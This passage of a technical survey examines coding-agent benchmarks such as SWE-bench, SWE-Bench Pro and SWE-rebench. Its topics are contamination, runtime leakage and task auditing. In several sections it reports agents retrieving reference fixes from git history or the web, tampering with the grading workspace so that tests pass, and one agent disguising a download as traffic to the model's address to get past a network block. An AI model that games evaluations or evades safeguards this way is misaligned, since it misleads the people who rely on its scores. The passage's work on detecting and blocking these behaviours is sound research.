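A benchmark can avoid fixes that models remember from training by using only new ones. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the whole process of building tasks. They started with about 450,000 pull requests, had a language model write the installation instructions, and kept 21,336 tasks that passed the usual checks before and after the fix. Their first benchmark used 294 of these tasks, from 169 repositories, and they keep adding new ones. They run every model themselves with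 the same simple scaffold. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, another benchmark that keeps adding recent issues.

Scores on SWE-rebench are well below those on SWE-bench Verified. AI-Radar (2026) reports 51.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-rebench's 48 tasks from January 2026, when the top score on Verified was about 81%. In the next round, according to AI Productivity, the same model reached 65.3%. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.0% to 64.4%. The tasks changed between rounds, but SWE-rebench also dropped its 80-step limit and removed worked examples from the prompt. Because scores shifted this much between two uncontaminated rounds, the gap to Verified can't be used to measure how much models remember from training.

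Fresh tasks may also have worse tests. Engineers reviewed every task in Verified, while SWE-rebench uses a language model to label task quality. Badertdinov and colleagues found that the model's judgements of the tests matched those of human reviewers 67% of the time. Tests that reject correct fixes would lower scores on the fresh tasks even if no model had ever seen a Verified task.

The ranking of models may be more stable than the scores. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.6%, slightly ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro at 56.5%. According to the leaderboard, Google had found the same order on Verified. Gemini 3 Flash is the model that reproduced a whole Django patch for OpenAI, yet its lead over Gemini 3 Pro did not depend on old tasks.

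### Secret tasks and private code

SWE-Bench Pro has three sets of tasks. The public set and the 858 held-out tasks come from different open-source projects, nearly all under the GPL or similar licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect the legal risk to keep such code out of commercial training data, but this is a guess about how companies behave, and OpenAI's probes found some contamination in the public set. The third set comes from private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

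GPT-5 and other models score far lower on the startups' code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, falls from 42.7% on the public tasks to 9.1%. Memory is unlikely to explain most of this drop, because OpenAI rarely found signs of it in the public set. The private projects are unfamiliar, and their tasks may be harder. The held-out set's projects resemble the public ones, so comparing those two sets would be fairer and could show whether publishing the tasks raised scores, although the held-out fixes are also online. Deng and colleagues released no scores for the held-out set.

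In *SWE-bench-secret*, Kio (2024) kept the choice of projects secret as well. The benchmark, also called SWE-Secret, has 457 tasks from three popular public repositories. Researchers submit an agent and get back its results with identifying details removed. SWE-agent with GPT-4o resolved 1.7% of a 58-task subset, compared with 18.3% of public tasks. AutoCodeRover resolved 3.4%, compared with 19.0%.

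Those percentages represent one and two resolved tasks. All the successes were on tasks from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends, and neither agent resolved any of the 29 older tasks. If memory were the main reason for the higher public scores, the agents should have done better on the older tasks. However, the two groups aren't directly comparable, because 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 come from one repository, which Kio excluded from the older group. Harder tasks explain the low scores at least as well as a lack of remembered fixes does.

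### Tasks with no earlier fix

The surest way to prevent a model from remembering a fix is to write a task that nobody has solved. The DeepSWE benchmark, which shares its name with a 2025 model, has 113 original tasks across 91 repositories. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which describes DeepSWE, also introduces 100 original tasks of its own, keeps 76 of them private, and compares its tasks with 93 public datasets to catch accidental overlap.

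Newly written tasks have no known fix for a model to remember, but the model can still use what it knows about a famous project. These tasks also need new tests, and handwritten tests can be weak, as TestJack's audit of DeepSWE showed. Once the builders publish a task and its solution, both can enter the next model's training data, so ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps most of its tasks private.

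## Fixes found while the agent is working

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still find it during the run, because the fixes for most benchmark tasks are public. This is called runtime leakage. The fix may be in the repository's stored history, on the web, or in other software on the same machine. A related problem is that when the grader runs in the agent's workspace, things other than the patch can affect the grade. Benchmark builders can prevent both problems, but some of the measures also remove information that a programmer would normally have.

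### Later commits in the repository's history

Git, the program that records a repository's history, stores every commit in a hidden folder next to the code. SWE-bench's setup script downloaded a project's whole repository, reset the visible files to the base commit and removed the link to the online original. But the download happened long after the fix, so the hidden folder still held the later commits, and an agent could find them through markers such as release tags.

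Epoch AI, which had published smaller versions of SWE-bench's containers, described this risk before the leak came to light. It argued that an agent should have a project's past history, as a human developer would, but nothing from after the fix. It left the later commits in place so that its containers would match the originals, and it thought the models of the time were unlikely to exploit them.

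In September 2025, a report in SWE-bench's issue tracker gave examples of agents finding fixes in a repository's history. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. It searched the full history and found the commit that had fixed the bug. The maintainers replied that their code to hide later commits had proved insufficient, and they released new containers without those commits. They also said that the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, all by recent models, though they had searched only quickly and could not yet check old trajectories automatically.

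Later measurements on another benchmark make that estimate plausible. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 models on SWE-Bench Pro in both the public containers, which had the same leak, and cleaned containers, which had the same files and past history but no later commits. The agents had no internet access in either case, so the comparison isolates the effect of the later commits. Nine of the 13 scores changed by less than one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 4, the model from the pytest example, scored 44.3% with the later commits and 44.1% without them.

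A few newer models lost more. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each lost three to four points. In a further test of four Qwen models, Qwen3-Coder Next fell from 57.8% to 43.4%, close to the 44.3% its developer had published. When Gupta and colleagues told the same model to inspect the history before editing any file, its score in the original containers rose to 64.5%. How much the leak raises scores therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

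The remedy is to delete all commits made after the base commit, along with the tags and branches that lead to them. Each benchmark needs this done separately. At Poolside, a company that trains coding models, one model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, with no matching rise on other benchmarks. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to the later commits. They found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's containers. SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, had removed other branches but kept release tags.

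### The public web

An agent with internet access can look up the merged pull request, the repaired file or a later release of the project. It may also find the benchmark's own data. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes one agent that found a copy of SWE-bench online, including the hidden tests and the reference patch. Another agent obtained the hidden test files and copied the exact error message they required.

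Agents also search for existing solutions in tasks other than bug fixing. In *GameLogicBench*, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked agents to program the rules of video games. For the 23 tasks set in full-sized projects, they ran five combinations of model and scaffold with and without open internet access. Four of the five retrieved code from the original projects, and all four scored higher with access. With so few tasks, one extra success adds more than four percentage points, so the results support the direction of the change better than its size.

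Adams and colleagues found it awkward to block GitHub, which hosts most of these projects. The software that prepares and grades the tasks also downloads files from GitHub, and an agent may have a good reason to read the source code of a library that the project uses. After the block, some agents looked for the fix in web archives, on the code-hosting site Bitbucket and in package registries, which distribute finished releases of software.

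An allow-list is stricter because it blocks every address that the benchmark's operator has not approved. The sealed setup in Jain's study may still let some fixes through. It allows package registries so that agents can install libraries, but a registry may also offer a later release of the project the agent is repairing.

Some evaluators restrict the agent's tools instead. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that bans web retrieval and two common ways of inspecting the commit history. If the scaffold can't enforce the history ban, the evaluators search the trajectory afterwards and count a successful run as failed if it used either method. As described, this rule would fail an agent that had read only old commits and miss one that reached the later commits by another route.

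### Installed software newer than the bug

A container may also include a version of the program in which the bug no longer exists. One SWE-bench Multilingual task comes from a 2019 issue in jq, a tool for processing structured data. According to Jain, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the system. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

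In this case the installed program revealed only that a fix existed. A Python package could reveal more, because it usually installs as readable source code. If another tool in the container depends on a recent release of the project under repair, the corrected file may be on disk.

Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's setup files generally don't specify exact software versions, so a container gets whatever versions are current on the day it is built. Distributing finished containers, as Epoch AI does, gives everyone the same versions, but those versions still date from the day of the build. To keep the agent from finding fixes this way, the builders have to specify versions that existed at the base commit and remove any newer copy of the project. For bugs from 2015, some of those versions may no longer be available.

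### A grader in the agent's workspace

SWE-Bench Pro originally ran the hidden tests in the container where the agent had just worked, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the result, even if it was not part of the patch. Such changes can accidentally make the agent fail unfairly. In 13 runs by Dan and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a component with one version of Node, which runs JavaScript, and the grader crashed because it used a different version. An agent can also tamper with the workspace so that the tests pass without a real fix, as a few agents did in their runs.

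The remedy for both problems is to save the agent's patch, apply it in a fresh container and run the tests there.

### Cursor's study of 731 runs

The most detailed public evidence on retrieved fixes comes from Jain's 2026 study for Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. Cursor benefits if people lose trust in public benchmarks, because it has its own benchmark, CursorBench, based on private code. However, the study also reports a very large drop for Composer, which Cursor had little commercial reason to publicize.

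Cursor built an agent to audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Max) on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the task text and the whole trajectory, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later commits in the repository's history. Jain does not report how often the auditor agreed with human readers, so the auditor's error rate is unknown.

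Cursor then ran the models in a sealed setup. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit before the agent started, and restored the history only for grading. It blocked all network access except to approved package registries. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

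The drops on SWE-bench Multilingual were generally smaller. The table shows each model at the highest effort setting tested, except Composer, which has only one entry.

| Model | Open setup | Sealed setup | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
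| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Sealing the setup changed comparisons between models. Composer 2.5 was almost three points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the open setup and more than four points behind it in the sealed one. Composer dropped from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between those two models disappeared.

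Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve fixes far more often. The three Claude Opus models fit that pattern, but Jain acknowledges that the GPT models do not. Claude Opus 5, a later model, doesn't fit it either. When Dan and colleagues gave the model open network access on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, only 32 runs (5.0%) contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own repository. The scaffold and task texts differed from Cursor's, so the cause of the lower rate is unclear.

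The prompt probably accounts for some of the variation. Cursor's agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when instructed to keep working without stopping. Different prompts or scaffolds may also explain why Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's study but almost seven points in Gupta and colleagues' study, which closed only the history channel. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error on Gupta and colleagues' open score for Opus 4.6 is about 1.6 points.

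Cursor's figures also partly reflect its use of old SWE-bench containers, which still had the history leak that the maintainers had since fixed. The maintainers made further corrections in early 2026.

### How much retrieved fixes raise a score

The 63% figure doesn't mean that 63% of the successes were undeserved, because an agent may look up a fix that it could have written itself.

Cursor reports a resolve rate of 87.1% on 731 tasks, or about 637 successes, and the agent retrieved the fix in 63% of those, or about 401. If it had needed all the retrieved fixes, it would have resolved only 236 tasks (32%) in the sealed setup. It resolved about 534, 103 fewer than without sealing. If all the lost successes had depended on retrieval, the agent could still fix roughly three-quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer.

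Dan and colleagues found a similar result while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. An unnamed frontier model had copied reference patches from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost in Cursor's study.

Some of those 114 tasks might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available, because agents don't solve exactly the same tasks every time. Counting changes in both directions helps show how much of the difference is due to chance. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for another repair of the benchmark, which blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. According to Dan and colleagues' summary, 186 of one model's passes became failures once the leaks were blocked, and 15 failures became passes.

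If blocking the leaks had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal. The net loss is 171 tasks, or 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 public tasks. That is larger than the losses in the other two studies, but the studies used different models and blocked different channels.

These comparisons suggest that runtime leakage added roughly 14 to 23 points to the scores of some strong models on SWE-Bench Pro. The effect on many others was close to zero, so subtracting a standard amount from every published score would be a mistake.

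The original tasks' tests also had unstated requirements, which gave agents an unusual reason to look up the fix, since copying the reference patch supplies the missing details. Some of the additional failures in a sealed setup may therefore be due to unfair tests rather than weak programming. Opus 5 resolved nearly all of the repaired tasks without web access, though it may have memorized some fixes.

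### What a sealed setup takes away

A sealed setup also removes legitimate help. An issue may contain a link to a longer discussion or a screenshot, and a programmer may need another library's documentation. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that its ban on web retrieval can prevent an agent from seeing everything in the original report, but keeps the ban because of the risk of leakage.

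Past commits can also help an agent by showing when and why a line changed, especially if an earlier change introduced the bug. Cursor's sealed setup deletes this history along with the later commits. Gupta and colleagues delete only the later commits, so the drops they report are easier to interpret.

Losing legitimate help probably explains little of the drop in Cursor's study. When Opus 4.6 lost access to the web and all history, its scores on both benchmarks barely changed. A newer model might make better use of the same resources, but losing them would explain a 14-point drop only if the model depended on them far more than Opus 4.6 did.

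### The locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues combine the measures against these leaks in what they call a locked protocol. It opens and closes the network at different stages of a run:

1. The builders remove the fixing commit from the repository's history in every container.
2. The evaluation software prepares the container with the network open, so that it can install the scaffold.
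3. Before the agent starts, the software restricts the network to the address of the model's provider. It also switches off web tools that run on the provider's computers, because a block inside the container would not affect them.
4. The agent works on the task. The software stops it after 49 minutes and saves the patch as it stands, even if the agent has not finished.
5. The software builds a fresh container and applies the patch there. It carries over nothing else from the agent's workspace.
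6. It opens the network again for the grader, because 32 of the tasks download other software during testing.
7. The grader restores the test files, adds the hidden tests and runs them. If the result differs from a grade taken in the agent's own workspace, the software grades the patch twice more in clean containers and uses the majority of the three clean results.
8. The team scans the trajectories for successful downloads and checks the patches for imitation libraries, which a fresh container would not remove.

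The allow-list in step 3 leaves fewer gaps than a list of blocked sites. In one run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model's address, and the system still blocked it. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* instead uses a list of blocked sites, which must include every site that might have a copy of the fix.

The time limit in step 4 can also affect the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, although in 65 of those it had already produced a passing patch. In a few tasks, Dan and colleagues also had to tell the agent about the environment, for instance that it had no network or that it should use a particular library version.

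### When searching is part of the job

Adams and colleagues argue against cutting off web access entirely. Searching for information is an important part of a coding agent's work for its users, so a score from a container without web access measures a different product from the one people use. Some benchmarks also cannot run without the web. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, requires the agent to download a video.

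It can also be hard to separate research from copying. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to recreate a program that produces images by simulating light. It took ideas from a small, well-known program that it found on its author's website, which was similar but did not contain the answer. Adams and colleagues regard finding a related problem that someone has already solved as a key engineering skill, and they are right that a ban on searching would prevent agents from using it.

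Even copying the exact fix can be good work. If a company uses an old version of Django and the bug is fixed in a newer one, adopting the existing fix is often sensible. An agent that writes its own patch instead takes more time and may introduce new mistakes. But a newly discovered bug usually has no published fix to copy. A benchmark made from old bugs can't measure how well an agent would fix new ones if the agent is free to look up the answers.

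Jain therefore recommends that evaluators decide which ability to measure, design the setup for it and describe that setup with the score. Reporting both open and sealed scores would be more informative than reporting either alone. The open score measures how well an agent solves problems with everything it can find, while the sealed score comes closer to measuring how well it repairs a bug that nobody has fixed.

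Newer tasks like those in SWE-rebench also come from merged pull requests, so each fix is already online when the agent starts, and evaluators still have to decide whether to restrict web access. Bugs from private code avoid this problem and let the agent use the web freely, which is Cursor's argument for CursorBench. However, outsiders can't inspect the tasks or check the grades.

Evaluators can also leave the web open and forbid only the copying. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt telling the agent not to use online solutions to the specific task or copy from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on a model that was especially prone to retrieving fixes, the instruction made retrieval less frequent but did not stop it. It also made the rule explicit, so an evaluator could fairly fail a run that broke it. The team is also developing language-model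 judges to find such runs, but these check only for the kinds of copying the team already knows about.

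## Auditing and repairing a set of tasks

Unfair tests, weak tests, revealing texts and open networks can all affect the same task, so benchmark maintainers have to look for them together. One review of each task is not enough. When Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro, a professional engineer reviewed every problem, clarified its description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that it could be solved. A year later, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks (66%) to make SWE-Bench Pro V2.

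### Checks that a program can run

The easiest check is to confirm that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. This detects a broken container or a test that can never fail, but little else.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* requires each grader to give the reference solution full marks, and to give zero to both the untouched repository and a change that has no effect. Nearly half of its 100 tasks also come with control patches that the grader must classify correctly. These include alternative solutions, which can expose false rejections, and lazy or adversarial patches, which can expose false acceptances.

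Repeated runs find unstable tests, which pass or fail at random. For SWE-sweep, Lieret and colleagues ran the tests ten times and kept only those that passed every time. Ten runs catch most badly unstable tests, but a test that fails one time in 20 still has a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). In 16 of the tasks that Dan and colleagues discarded, the list of fail-to-pass tests named a whole test file instead of individual tests, so any random or unrelated failure in that file would cause a correct patch to be rejected.

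The grading software needs checking too. In SWE-Bench Pro, it sometimes started up to 128 parallel workers for a small test file and crashed with the message "no tests ran". The program that read the JavaScript results cut off test names at the first parenthesis and lost some failures.

### A model compares the text with the tests

Dan and colleagues ran an automated audit that flagged 387 of the 731 tasks. Engineers revised the flagged tasks until about 700 of the 731 passed. The team then ran two more audits.

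In the first, which they call the artifact audit, a language model compared each task's text with its hidden tests and reference patch, without running any code. It looked for six patterns:

- The tests require something that the text omits.
- The text contradicts the tests.
- The text copies details of the tests or the solution.
- No graded test checks some of the changed behaviour.
- The tests read a data file that nothing creates.
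- The list of graded tests names a whole file.

A human auditor reviewed the model's findings, and this audit flagged 161 tasks.

### A model reads the failed runs

The second audit, the failure audit, examines failed agent runs. The team ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in its developer's scaffold and in a minimal one called mini-swe-agent. For each failed run, a language model read the trajectory, the patch, the test log and the graded tests, then judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. It flagged the task if the patch followed a reasonable reading of the task's text but failed the tests.

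One such task comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The task's instructions were to use the name of an application's folder if the agent couldn't read the application's name. Two of the four setups did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample` because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending.

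The failure audit flagged 54 tasks, only 15 of which the artifact audit had found. A failed run can reveal an unstated requirement that a reader of the task would overlook. But it does little to expose leaked solutions or weak tests, because those make agents pass. TestJack looks for mistakes in patches that passed, which neither audit did.

### Engineers rule on each flag

Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging all 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. For each claim, an engineer recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the line that showed this. A second engineer independently reviewed the high-priority flags, and the project team then checked those flags again.

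The engineers edited a task's text if the fault was there, but usually excluded the task if the fault was in the tests, data files or container, because the team had decided never to change a test to suit the text. Of the 200 flagged tasks, they repaired 68, left 43 unchanged and excluded 89.

Flags for solution leakage were the least reliable. The engineers rejected 26 and upheld about 22, at least in part. They rejected only 19 of the other flags, or about one in eight. A model that is given the reference patch probably mistakes a detailed description of the required behaviour for a leak. In OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task, but OpenAI's filter had flagged tasks for different reasons, so the two results are hard to compare.

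### Solving the task from its text alone

An engineer who has seen the tests can't easily judge whether an edited text is clear to someone who hasn't. So a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the edited text. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Dan and colleagues call this step blind re-implementation.

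A pass shows that the text contains enough information for one professional programmer. Another reasonable solution might still fail, and a text that gives away the fix would pass easily. It is also unclear how many texts went through the check. According to the abstract, a second engineer verified every revised text, but the account of the final review, in which another 116 texts were edited, does not mention this step.

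Models can do the same job more cheaply. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) describe a benchmark of 5,600 requests. A model wrote the text of each request with access to the developers' tests. Two other checks resemble those for V2. Three models from different families had to accept each text, and the developers' own patches had to pass every hidden test. Two models also attempted each request from its text alone, and together they solved 78%. The team searched the remaining requests for missing requirements, then either rewrote each request or kept it as hard but fair. That decision is difficult because a request that both models fail may be unclear or merely hard. A human solution would often show which it is, but getting 5,600 of them would be very expensive.

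### What the repair changed

The table counts each repaired or discarded task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The text gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The text contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the text omits | 119 | 22 |
| The tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
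| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 tasks overstates how many were unfair. In 223 of the 228 tasks with repaired grading software or containers, the team changed only grading files. For example, it narrowed scripts that had run a whole repository's tests. Those scripts could time out or run out of memory, but they did not necessarily produce wrong grades. Another 15 repairs reworded texts without correcting any defect. The first four rows, which cover faults in the texts and tests, add up to 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

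The two audits flagged 200 tasks, but these included only 68 of the 391 that the team eventually repaired. A final review of the whole set led to most of the other repairs, including 94 of the 119 for omitted requirements. Each pass found faults that earlier passes had missed, so V2 probably still has some.

Weak tests are the most likely remaining fault. The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded nearly every task whose tests they judged too weak. One such task came from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The task's hidden tests checked only how a new cache handled errors, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed.

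The team found insufficient tests in 34 tasks, or 4.7% of the benchmark. Yao and colleagues had used TestJack to reject 29.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing patches on SWE-Bench Pro. The first figure counts tasks and the second counts patches, but the difference is large enough to suggest that V2 still accepts a fair amount of incomplete work.

### Why a cleaned score can rise or fall

Repairing unfair tasks raises scores, while closing leaks lowers them. Let N be the original number of tasks and p the number an agent passed. The maintainers discard d tasks, of which the agent had passed d<sub>p</sub>. On the remaining tasks, it loses l passes when the leaks are closed and gains g passes from fairer texts and grading. Its new resolve rate is

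$$R' = \frac{p - d_p - l + g}{N - d}$$

Suppose an agent had passed 585 of the 731 tasks (80.0%), including 30 of the 89 that were discarded. That leaves 555 passes on the remaining 642 tasks. If 110 of those passes become failures and 80 failures become passes, the new rate is 525 out of 642, or 81.8%. These figures are invented, but they show that a score can barely change even when 190 of the remaining tasks are graded differently.

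Dan and colleagues give examples of both effects. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had failed 44 runs because they edited a data file that the hidden tests also change, and the old grading software could not handle the conflict. None of their runs now fails for this reason. Of the 27 tasks with repaired texts that the team followed up, every earlier setup had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Blocking GitHub had the opposite effect on one model, which lost about a third of the passes for which it had copied the fix.

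The gains seem to have outweighed the losses. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest system on V2, scores 87.2% with the network closed, almost the same as Cursor measured for Claude Opus 4.8 on the original tasks with the network open. Haiku 5.5 may be a better model, however. A more direct comparison would need the same system's scores on both versions, but the V2 results table covers only the repaired tasks.

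### The Hard split

All 11 systems score between 87.2% and 99.4% on the full set, which leaves little room to distinguish the best ones. On the Hard split, a subset of 51 difficult tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. To build this split, the team took the 54 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed and removed three after an expert review.

The 51 hard tasks separate some systems that score similarly on the full set. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra resolves 46 of the hard tasks and Gemini resolves 30. The hard tasks do not separate the top four systems, partly because each task is worth about two percentage points. A system that resolves 45 of the 51 scores 88.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 94%.

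Which tasks count as "hard" also depends on which models' failures were used to select them. GPT-5.6 Terra does worse than Gemini on the full set, failing 49 tasks to Gemini's 33, but far better on the Hard split, where it fails only seven to Gemini's 21. If Gemini's failures helped to select the split, its low score there is partly a result of that selection, but Dan and colleagues do not name the five families.

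Some of the original failures may have been due more to unclear texts than to difficult bugs. The team selected the tasks based on those original failures and then edited 39 of the 51 texts, so the failures may not recur.

### Do the auditing models have an advantage?

The failure audit used runs from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which both also appear in the results, with Opus 5 in first place. The audit could have led to the repair of a test that unfairly rejected one of their patches, but it did not examine the failures of Gemini or Haiku.

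The repairs do not adopt the auditing models' interpretations. In the vuls task, the agents had kept the `.app` ending, but the revised text requires removing it. The hidden test did not change, so the repair helps any agent that reads the text.

The choice of which tasks to examine could still introduce bias. Suppose a task's text omits a requirement that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 both happen to guess, while Gemini makes a different, equally reasonable choice. Gemini then fails unfairly, and nothing prompts the failure audit to flag the task. Discarding tasks could have a similar effect, because the two auditing models had failed some of the discarded tasks.

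The advantage from taking part in the failure audit is probably small. That audit contributed only 39 tasks that the artifact audit had not already flagged, engineers ruled on every flag, and the final review covered the whole set. Kimi K3, which took no part in the failure audit, scores 97.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.5%. This is weak evidence, because Kimi K3 may be better at these tasks.

Dan and colleagues do not answer the objection. The two limitations they list concern memorized fixes and forgeries inside patches. However, they release the grade for each task, so outsiders can check whether the ranking changes without the tasks from the failure audit. A better test would repeat the audit with failed runs from Gemini and Haiku and count how many new flags the engineers uphold.

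A more serious bias may favour strong agents in general. Failures are audited for unfairness, but there is no equivalent audit for undeserved passes. If maintainers investigate only the failures of the strongest agents, those agents' scores will approach 100% even if some of their passing patches are wrong. At least one system passes each task's tests. This shows only that a passing patch exists for each task, which the reference patch had already shown, but Dan and colleagues take it as independent confirmation that every task is solvable.

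### SWE-sweep's filters

For SWE-sweep, Lieret and colleagues discarded doubtful bugs instead of repairing them, which was practical because they had so many candidates.

| Stage | Bugs left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 704,386 |
| After checks for size, duplicates, missing tests and changes that fix no bug | 146,520 |
| The patches apply to the chosen commit | 19,470 |
| The tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 9,057 |
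| Quality control | 4,068 |

The last stage includes a vote on whether the repository shows the correct behaviour. The three judges, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all had to accept a candidate for it to pass. The same rule applied to other questions, such as whether the tests would accept any reasonable fix. Opus 5 was the strictest on correct behaviour, accepting 64% of the candidates, compared with 73% for Sol and 74% for Gemini.

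Unanimity helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Four of the researchers therefore reviewed a random sample of 50 bugs that had passed. At least three of the four accepted 47 of the bugs before reading the models' reasoning, and 49 afterwards. The first result (94%) is better evidence, because the models' reasoning could have swayed the reviewers. With only 50 bugs, the true share could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. The reviewers spent only one to three minutes per bug. Because the sample included only bugs that had passed, it can't be used to estimate how many good bugs the models rejected.

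A stricter check gave a model only the repository and the hidden tests, and had it search for evidence to support everything the tests required. It flagged about 12.4% of the bugs. Lieret and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the share of bugs with unfair tests, since the model may have missed some evidence. But it may also have accepted poor evidence, so the true share could be higher.

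SWE-sweep has the same conflict as V2, because Opus 5 and Sol both helped select the bugs and were then tested on them. Lieret and colleagues do discuss whether the selection favours certain models. They point out that every agent receives the selection criteria, and that Sol attempts more fixes of any kind than Opus 5 and also scores higher.

The second argument is weak. It compares only two models, both of which served as judges, so it cannot show whether the selection disadvantages other models. Also, Sol attempted about ten times as many fixes as Opus 5 but resolved fewer than four times as many of the benchmark's bugs. This could mean that Opus 5 chose its fixes more carefully, or that the selected bugs suit it better.

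### What a published score should carry

Readers can't tell from a percentage alone how a benchmark was audited or repaired. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, publishers would report with each score how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluators did about leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would also give a separate score for that part.

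This record should also list the tasks, because evaluators leave out different ones. For example, Epoch AI mentions a SWE-bench Verified score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that covers 489 of the 500 tasks.

The second score is the most useful part of the proposal because it shows how much the known faults matter. It also requires auditors to publish their verdict on each task. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for announcing that many tasks were broken without releasing its verdicts on individual tasks, which left others unable to calculate a cleaner score. Differences between the two scores may also reflect difficulty, since the cleaner tasks may be easier or harder than the rest.

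The table applies the proposal to the top result on V2, with a last row for passing patches, which Ganhotra's summary does not mention.

| Information | Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|
| System | Claude Opus 5 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, in Claude Code |
| Tasks resolved | 638 of 642 (99.4%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 98.4% to 99.8% |
| Audit | 391 tasks repaired and 89 discarded, out of 731 |
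| Unstated requirements | Main defect in 141 tasks, of which 119 repaired and 22 discarded |
| Leakage | Network closed except to the model, fixing commits removed, memorized fixes still possible |
| Score on the original 731 tasks | Missing from the results table |
| Audit of passing patches | Scans for forged software and downloads, but no search for incomplete fixes |

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on Expert-SWE without describing the tasks or how they were checked. A company could fill in most of this table and still keep its tasks secret to protect them from future training data.

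## How resolve rates change with model size, training and reasoning effort

A higher resolve rate can come from a larger model, better training or more reasoning on each task. New commercial models usually change all three at once, so their scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

### Larger models with the same training

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose the sizes of their current models, so the clearest evidence on the effect of size comes from open models. Several research teams have trained a smaller and a larger model by the same method and run both on SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists these results, mostly from 2025, alongside its own.

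| Model or training method | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Difference in points |
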